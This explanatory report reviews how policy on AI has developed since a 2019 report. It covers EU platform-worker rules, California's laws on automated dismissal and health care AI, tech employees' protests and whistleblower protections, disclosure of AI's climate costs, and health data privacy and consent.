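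Several of these rules respond to known abuses. Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas, and nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing such systems, and to give workers a private channel where they can organise.

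Most of the directive's rules on software also protect people who really are self-employed, so a courier does not have to win a case about employment status first. But the directive applies only to digital labour platforms, so it does not cover an ordinary Amazon warehouse, however closely software controls the staff there.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. Unions fear that some of the remaining countries will use the process to weaken existing protections, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to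 implement law protecting delivery*.

Germany was the only country to abstain when governments adopted the directive, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), and it had not published a draft law by the deadline. Bronowicka and Kocher's *Employees without Employers* (2026) reports that food delivery platforms there use subcontractors, and that the chamber representing Germany's states wants to require the platforms to employ their riders directly. A presumption of employment helps riders less if their official employer is a small subcontractor and the platform still runs the app.

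The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so until a country passes its own law, a courier there generally cannot use the directive against a private company. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, but this takes years. Meanwhile, older laws offer some protection. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, probably under the EU's data protection rules, which restrict important decisions that software makes alone.

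During the negotiations, Uber warned that turning drivers into employees would mean less work and higher fares. That objection applies much less to the rules on explanations and human review, because a platform can follow them while its drivers remain self-employed.

### California's law on AI and dismissal

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers ordinary workplaces as well. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision with other relevant information.

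The worker must then receive a written notice that the employer primarily used AI, a description of the data involved and the name of a person who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the employers' law firm CDF Labor Law, notes that the law also gives workers access to data behind the decision.

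Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. According to HR Dive, he objected that it placed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and failed to deal directly with misuse. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) reports that he also thought coming state privacy rules would cover part of the problem. His objection about notices was fair, because SB 7 also covered decisions such as hiring and promotion, and would have required notices for many routine uses of software. SB 947 addresses that objection by concentrating on discipline and dismissal, but job applicants get no such review when software rejects them, and employers can still use software to set quotas.

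Unions sponsored SB 947, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Hospitals opposed it too, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. A large employer would face real costs, since managers need time to check the reason for each dismissal. But without those checks, the employer cannot know how many of its dismissals are mistakes.

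Had the new law applied to Amazon's 2019 system, the company could have argued that it did not rely "solely" on software, because supervisors could override the system. The rule on relying "primarily" on software would probably have applied, and a supervisor would have needed further evidence. But the law lets that evidence come from personnel files, which may contain little except earlier warnings from the same software. The protection will depend on whether officials and courts accept those warnings as corroboration.

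Newsom signed three other workplace laws that day, including the ban on inferring employees' emotions (AB 1883). SB 951 requires employers to disclose when AI is a substantial cause of a mass layoff.

### Engineers who protested

Crawford and colleagues wanted companies to let workers trace where their work goes, who uses it and for what purpose, because much AI has many uses. An engineer who trains a system to recognise objects from the air may not know whether a customer will use it to find flood victims or to aim weapons. Sales staff and executives negotiate the contract, and its terms are often secret.

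Tech employees organised widely in 2019. At Amazon, 8,695 workers signed a letter asking for a serious climate plan. Shareholders rejected their proposal in May, but in September, the day before a planned walkout, Amazon promised to reach net zero emissions by 2040. Microsoft employees protested against a $480 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented reality headsets, but the company kept the contract. The software company Chef gave in that September and said it would not renew its contracts with two American immigration agencies.

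In November 2019 Google dismissed four employees active in organising. Google said they had broken data security rules, partly by looking up internal material unrelated to their jobs, while the employees said it was punishing them for organising. A year later the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully firing one of the four and another colleague. The case shows why a right to know would be hard to write. An engineer who wants to trace a contract has to open documents outside their job, but a company has good reasons to limit who can read them.

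Dismissals continued. Amazon fired two leaders of its climate group in 2020 and settled their case the next year. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and said they had disrupted the workplace. After the 2018 protests, Google had promised in its AI principles not to build weapons or surveillance systems that violate international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. A year later more than 800 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to disclose and end its work for immigration agencies.

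The clearest success of these years came at Microsoft, which cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025. Employees had protested for more than a year about the company's sales to the Israeli military, and Microsoft fired several of them in 2025. That August *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and the company then investigated.

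The staff campaign probably helped, but Microsoft credited the newspaper's reporting, and the larger relationship with the military continued. Microsoft also said that, for privacy reasons, it had not looked at the customer's content. Even with a right to know, its engineers could have learned only part of how their work was used, because Microsoft did not know the rest.

### Whistleblower protections

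Legal protection has advanced most for employees who report dangers. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in an open letter for a right to warn the public about AI risks. OpenAI had recently dropped exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have also covered people who report breaches of the AI Act.

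Either law gives little protection to an engineer who objects to a lawful military or immigration contract, because the contract may involve neither a catastrophe of that kind nor a breach. Both laws also protect only people who have already discovered something to report. No American or EU law appears to require a company to tell its engineers who is using their work and for what.

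## What did the report ask about climate costs and health data, and what followed?

Crawford and colleagues wanted algorithmic impact assessments to cover climate, health and the displacement of residents as well as bias. Canada already did part of this. Since 2019, its federal departments have had to fill in a questionnaire before automating a decision, and the score determines how many safeguards the system needs. The questions cover how the decision, such as whether to grant a permit to fell trees, could affect people's health and the sustainability of ecosystems, but not the electricity the software uses. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, public bodies and some private companies must assess risks to people's fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. Those risks can include harm to health, but the article does not mention climate. Neither assessment appears to cover displacement.

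The report also made demands about climate costs and health data. Governments now collect more energy figures from the industry than in 2019, but they publish few of them. No American or EU law requires informed consent for all health-related AI, though Washington State requires consent for much of the health data that companies collect outside hospitals.

### The demand for climate figures

Under Recommendation 5, governments would make large AI providers publish the climate impact of their work. Developers and researchers would get notices showing the climate impact of their own use of a provider's computers. Companies would report emissions separately from carbon offsets (emission cuts elsewhere that a company pays for and subtracts from its own total) and similar measures. Governments would use the figures when making AI policy.

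Keeping offsets separate matters because the accounting rules are generous. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, explain that a company can use a megawatt-hour of dirty electricity in Georgia in July and cancel it out by buying a megawatt-hour of clean energy in Montana in November. Most of these researchers worked at Google, and they wrote that the remaining carbon from Google's training was "zero even today" because the company bought enough offsets and renewable energy. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3.1 models produced 11,390 tonnes of emissions based on the local electricity mix, and none after counting its renewable energy purchases.

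### The 600,000-pound model

The 2019 report said that creating one language model could emit about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide. The figure came from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), in which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum ran several models for up to a day each and measured the chips' power draw. They multiplied the power by the training times that the models' developers had reported, added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and converted the electricity into emissions using the US average for emissions per unit of electricity.

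By this method, training one large Transformer, an early version of the design behind today's chatbots, produced 192 pounds of emissions. The figure of 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes, was for an automated search at Google, in which software tried about 15,000 variations on the Transformer to find a better design. Developers can reuse the winning design for years without repeating the search each time they train a model. Many readers confused the search with training a single model. In a 2019 post for the institute, Dobbe and Whittaker attributed the larger figure to training a single model and compared it to the emissions from 125 return flights between New York and Beijing.

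The estimate was also much too high for the search itself. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that Google tested full-size models. According to Patterson and colleagues, who included the engineers behind the search, Google had used a smaller model, which reduced the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and had given it an eighth as much text per step. Correcting for both differences lowered the estimate 18.7-fold, to 15.2 tonnes.

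The rest of the correction came from Google's equipment. Its chips did about 3.3 times as much work per unit of energy as those assumed in the estimate, and its data centre had an energy overhead of only 10%. The search ran on 200 chips for 6.8 days, and each chip drew 208 watts on average. With the overhead, that comes to about 7,500 kilowatt-hours. At 0.431 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the search emitted 3.2 tonnes, an 88th of the original estimate and about as much as three passengers' return flights between San Francisco and New York.

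So the figure was poor evidence of AI's effect on the climate in 2019, but the mistake does show why disclosure matters. Strubell and colleagues could not find public data on the power draw of Google's chips, and Google had scattered the details of the smaller model over several sections of its paper. They were careful and were still off by a factor of 88. The correction took almost two years and had to come from Google, which had an interest in a lower number. Patterson and colleagues themselves concluded that researchers should publish the energy use of large projects, because outsiders cannot reliably work it out later.

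In the same correction, Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the mistaken figure for the search. The report's claim about a single model was wrong when it appeared, but a year later it would have understated the emissions from training GPT-3.

Training also accounts for the smaller part of total energy use. Patterson and colleagues cited estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80–90% of machine learning work was running finished models for users. A company could therefore publish accurate training figures for every model and still leave out most of its energy use, so the report was right to ask for the whole industry's impact.

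### Data centres and oil companies

In 2021, people could reasonably doubt that data centres would become a serious climate problem. Patterson and colleagues cited research showing that data centres' electricity use had grown by only 6% since 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. Dobbe and Whittaker had warned of a "rebound effect", in which making a service more efficient increases its use so much that the savings disappear.

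Data centres' electricity use has since risen quickly. The International Energy Agency estimates that they used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, a little under 2% of the world's electricity. In November 2026 it projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for around three quarters of the increase. Efficiency gains have not prevented this growth, but these figures don't show whether the gains caused it.

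The report also objected to AI companies selling their technology to the oil industry. Dobbe and Whittaker noted that Amazon had advertised machine learning for "Predicting the Next Oil Field in Seconds" and that Microsoft and Google were also seeking oil companies' business. Amazon employees had demanded an end to such work in their climate letter. In May 2020, Greenpeace documented contracts between the three companies and oil producers. Google responded by promising to build no more custom AI tools for extraction (O'Brien 2020, *Google says it won't build AI tools for oil and gas drillers*, Associated Press). It kept its existing contracts, and Amazon and Microsoft made no such promise.

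These sales may add more to emissions than the data centres do. TechRepublic's *Could AI Increase Fossil Fuel Emissions in APAC Oil and Gas?* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed study that modelled what happens if AI makes both fossil fuels and renewable energy cheaper to produce. Across 64 scenarios, global emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The advocacy group Public Citizen puts that at 3.3 to 13.3 times the current emissions of data centres.

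The result depends on assumptions about how much AI helps each industry, and two of the study's four authors campaign against such sales. Still, it points to a gap in recommendation 5, since a cloud company could disclose all the electricity it uses without mentioning the oil its customers find. Dobbe and Whittaker had wanted regulators to curb the use of AI for extraction, but the report's twelve recommendations do not include that proposal.

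### Who gets to see the figures?

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to document how much energy a model uses, or to estimate it from the computing involved. They must give this information to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but the public and businesses that build products on the model have no right to see it. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk.

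Another EU law has, since 2024, required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their use of electricity, water and renewable energy. The European Commission publishes totals, which do not separate AI from other computing, and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

California's SB 253 comes closer to public disclosure. Companies with revenues above $1 billion that do business in the state must publish their emissions, and the state's air regulator set August 2026 as the first deadline. The accounting standard behind the law does not let companies subtract offsets. But each company reports one total, and Amazon's also includes its vans and warehouses.

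The United States has no equivalent federal rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's financial markets, adopted climate disclosure requirements for listed companies in March 2024, suspended them a month later and stopped defending them in court in 2025.

Some companies have published figures voluntarily. In July 2025 the French developer Mistral said its Large 2 model had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions through training and 18 months of use, and each page-long answer caused 1.14 grams. A month later Google said a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and caused 0.03 grams of emissions.

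Google's emissions figure for a prompt leaves out training and is lowered by the company's purchases of clean energy. At the American average for 2020, which Patterson and colleagues give as 0.429 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the same prompt would emit about 0.10 grams, more than three times as much. Mistral's reported figure for an answer is 38 times Google's, but the two companies measured different things. A compulsory standard would make such figures comparable, which is a better reason to adopt one than any single company's total.

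| Part of recommendation 5 | Closest match by December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory public disclosure | California's SB 253; EU reporting on data centres | Public figures for AI alone |
| Cost notices to developers | Emissions dashboards that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer cloud customers | A legal duty to provide them |
| Figures kept apart from offsets | SB 253's accounting standard | The same rule for figures on individual models |
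| Use of the data in AI policy | EU work on a rating scheme for data centres | A duty to weigh climate costs before using AI |

The United States has moved away from the last of these demands. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed reducing environmental review so that companies could build data centres faster.

### Why removing names does not make records anonymous

Under HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, a hospital can share records without patients' consent once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, including names and exact dates. The report argued that this was no longer enough, because software can identify patients from the remaining data.

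Suppose a dataset covers a million people and lists each person's sex, year of birth and the first three digits of their postcode. If there are 80 birth years and 900 postcode areas, there are 144,000 combinations, so about seven people share each one. If one of those seven has a disease that affects one person in 1,000, the other six almost certainly don't, so that patient's record is unique. Software can then match it to a record with the same details from another hospital.

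Crawford and colleagues cited research that linked two sets of health records in roughly this way, without using names. The match does not identify the patient, but it produces a longer history, which is easier to connect to a record that includes a name. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's hospital records by comparing them with a voter list.

Scans of the head have a different weakness, because they record the shape of the face. In 2019 researchers at the Mayo Clinic reconstructed images of 84 volunteers' faces from MRI scans and used facial recognition software to compare them with photographs. The software ranked the right person first in 83% of cases, though finding a match among 84 people is much easier than searching a whole city. Hospitals can also blur the face before sharing a scan, but this may remove data that some researchers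 need.

The report's main legal example was a lawsuit against Google and the University of Chicago Medical Center. The hospital had given Google several years of patient records that included doctors' notes and the dates of visits. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, argued in 2019 that Google could identify the patients because it also knew where many people's phones had been on those dates.

A federal court dismissed the case in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023. Dinerstein had not alleged that Google identified anyone, and Google's contract with the hospital forbade it to try. The decision makes sense if courts should only compensate people for harm that has happened or is about to happen. But patients have almost no way to find out whether a company has matched a record to them, so lawsuits after the fact are weak protection.

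### Consent and the patients who cannot give it

Recommendation 12 called on lawmakers to require informed consent before any personal data was used in health-related AI. Developers would have to explain the risks and benefits, get people's agreement and give them a real chance to withdraw. Medical researchers commonly work this way, but the report said AI engineers often collected training data from wherever they could find it.

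The main objection is that people who consent differ from people who don't, or can't. In the early 2000s, a Canadian stroke registry had to ask patients for consent and enrolled only about half of them. Among those who enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the others. Many of the sickest patients had died or gone home before anyone could ask them. Software trained only on the patients who consented would badly underestimate how dangerous a stroke is.

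A strict consent rule could therefore harm the people the report was meant to protect, if poor or very ill patients are harder to reach. It would also stop some research on old records, because nobody can trace all the patients. These are good reasons to allow exceptions for supervised research, but much weaker reasons to let a phone app sell its users' data, since the app can easily ask for their consent.

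Washington State's My Health My Data Act applies mostly to the second kind of case. Since March 2024, companies have needed consent to collect health data beyond what a customer's request requires, separate consent to share it, and signed permission to sell it. The law also covers health information that companies infer from other data, such as a pregnancy guessed from shopping. That fits the report's concern about technology companies inferring people's health from their walks, sleep and food shopping. However, the act exempts records that HIPAA covers, so it would not have changed what the Chicago hospital could give Google.

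The EU's European Health Data Space regulation, which took effect in March 2025, will let researchers and companies apply for access to health records, including to train AI. Most of the rules on this access start in 2029. Applicants will have to work inside a secure system and may not try to identify patients or use the records to set insurance prices or target advertising. Anyone can opt out without giving a reason, although a country may override refusals for some important public purposes.

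An opt-out system keeps the data more complete because few people opt out. In England, which has a similar system, about one patient in 20 had opted out by 2023. But the number may be low partly because people do not know they have a choice, and not opting out does not meet the report's standard for informed consent.

### Optum's algorithm and clinical decisions

Consent would not have fixed the report's best example of unfair medical software, an algorithm from the health services company Optum. American hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. It gave each patient a risk score, and hospitals automatically considered those with the top 3% of scores. The score actually predicted how much the patient's care would cost in the following year.

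Cost is an unreliable measure of medical need because someone who cannot afford treatment or get time off work may be very ill and cost little. It is still an attractive substitute because insurers record it for everyone and sick people usually cost more. In October 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of nearly 50,000 patients at one hospital. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than equally ill white patients. At the score that qualified patients for automatic consideration, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing patients by health would have raised the Black share of those automatically considered from 17.7% to 46.5%.

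The algorithm did not use race and predicted costs accurately for both groups, but costs were the wrong thing to predict. When the researchers worked with the company on a version that also predicted illness, the disparity fell by 84%. The study is also a strong argument against applying recommendation 12 rigidly, because the researchers needed complete records, including race, and might have missed the problem if they could have used only the records of patients who signed a form.

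California passed two laws relevant to such software in September 2026, and both take effect in January 2027. SB 503 requires developers and health providers to look for biased effects in AI that assists decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Developers must also describe their training data and how they tested the system, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The law would probably cover a score like Optum's if doctors used it to plan treatment, but this is less clear if administrators used it to fill places in a programme.

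The other law, AB 1979, requires health providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff can exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. It bars AI from performing on its own any clinical function that requires a licence, and extends medical confidentiality rules to health care chatbots. The California Nurses Association sponsored the law, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), and the California Hospital Association was neutral after amendments.

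On the same day, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation when they overrule AI. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports his objection that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. His concern about who should hear the complaints is reasonable, and a medical board could have heard them instead. A nurse can lawfully reject the software's advice, but has gained no new protection if the hospital that bought it objects.
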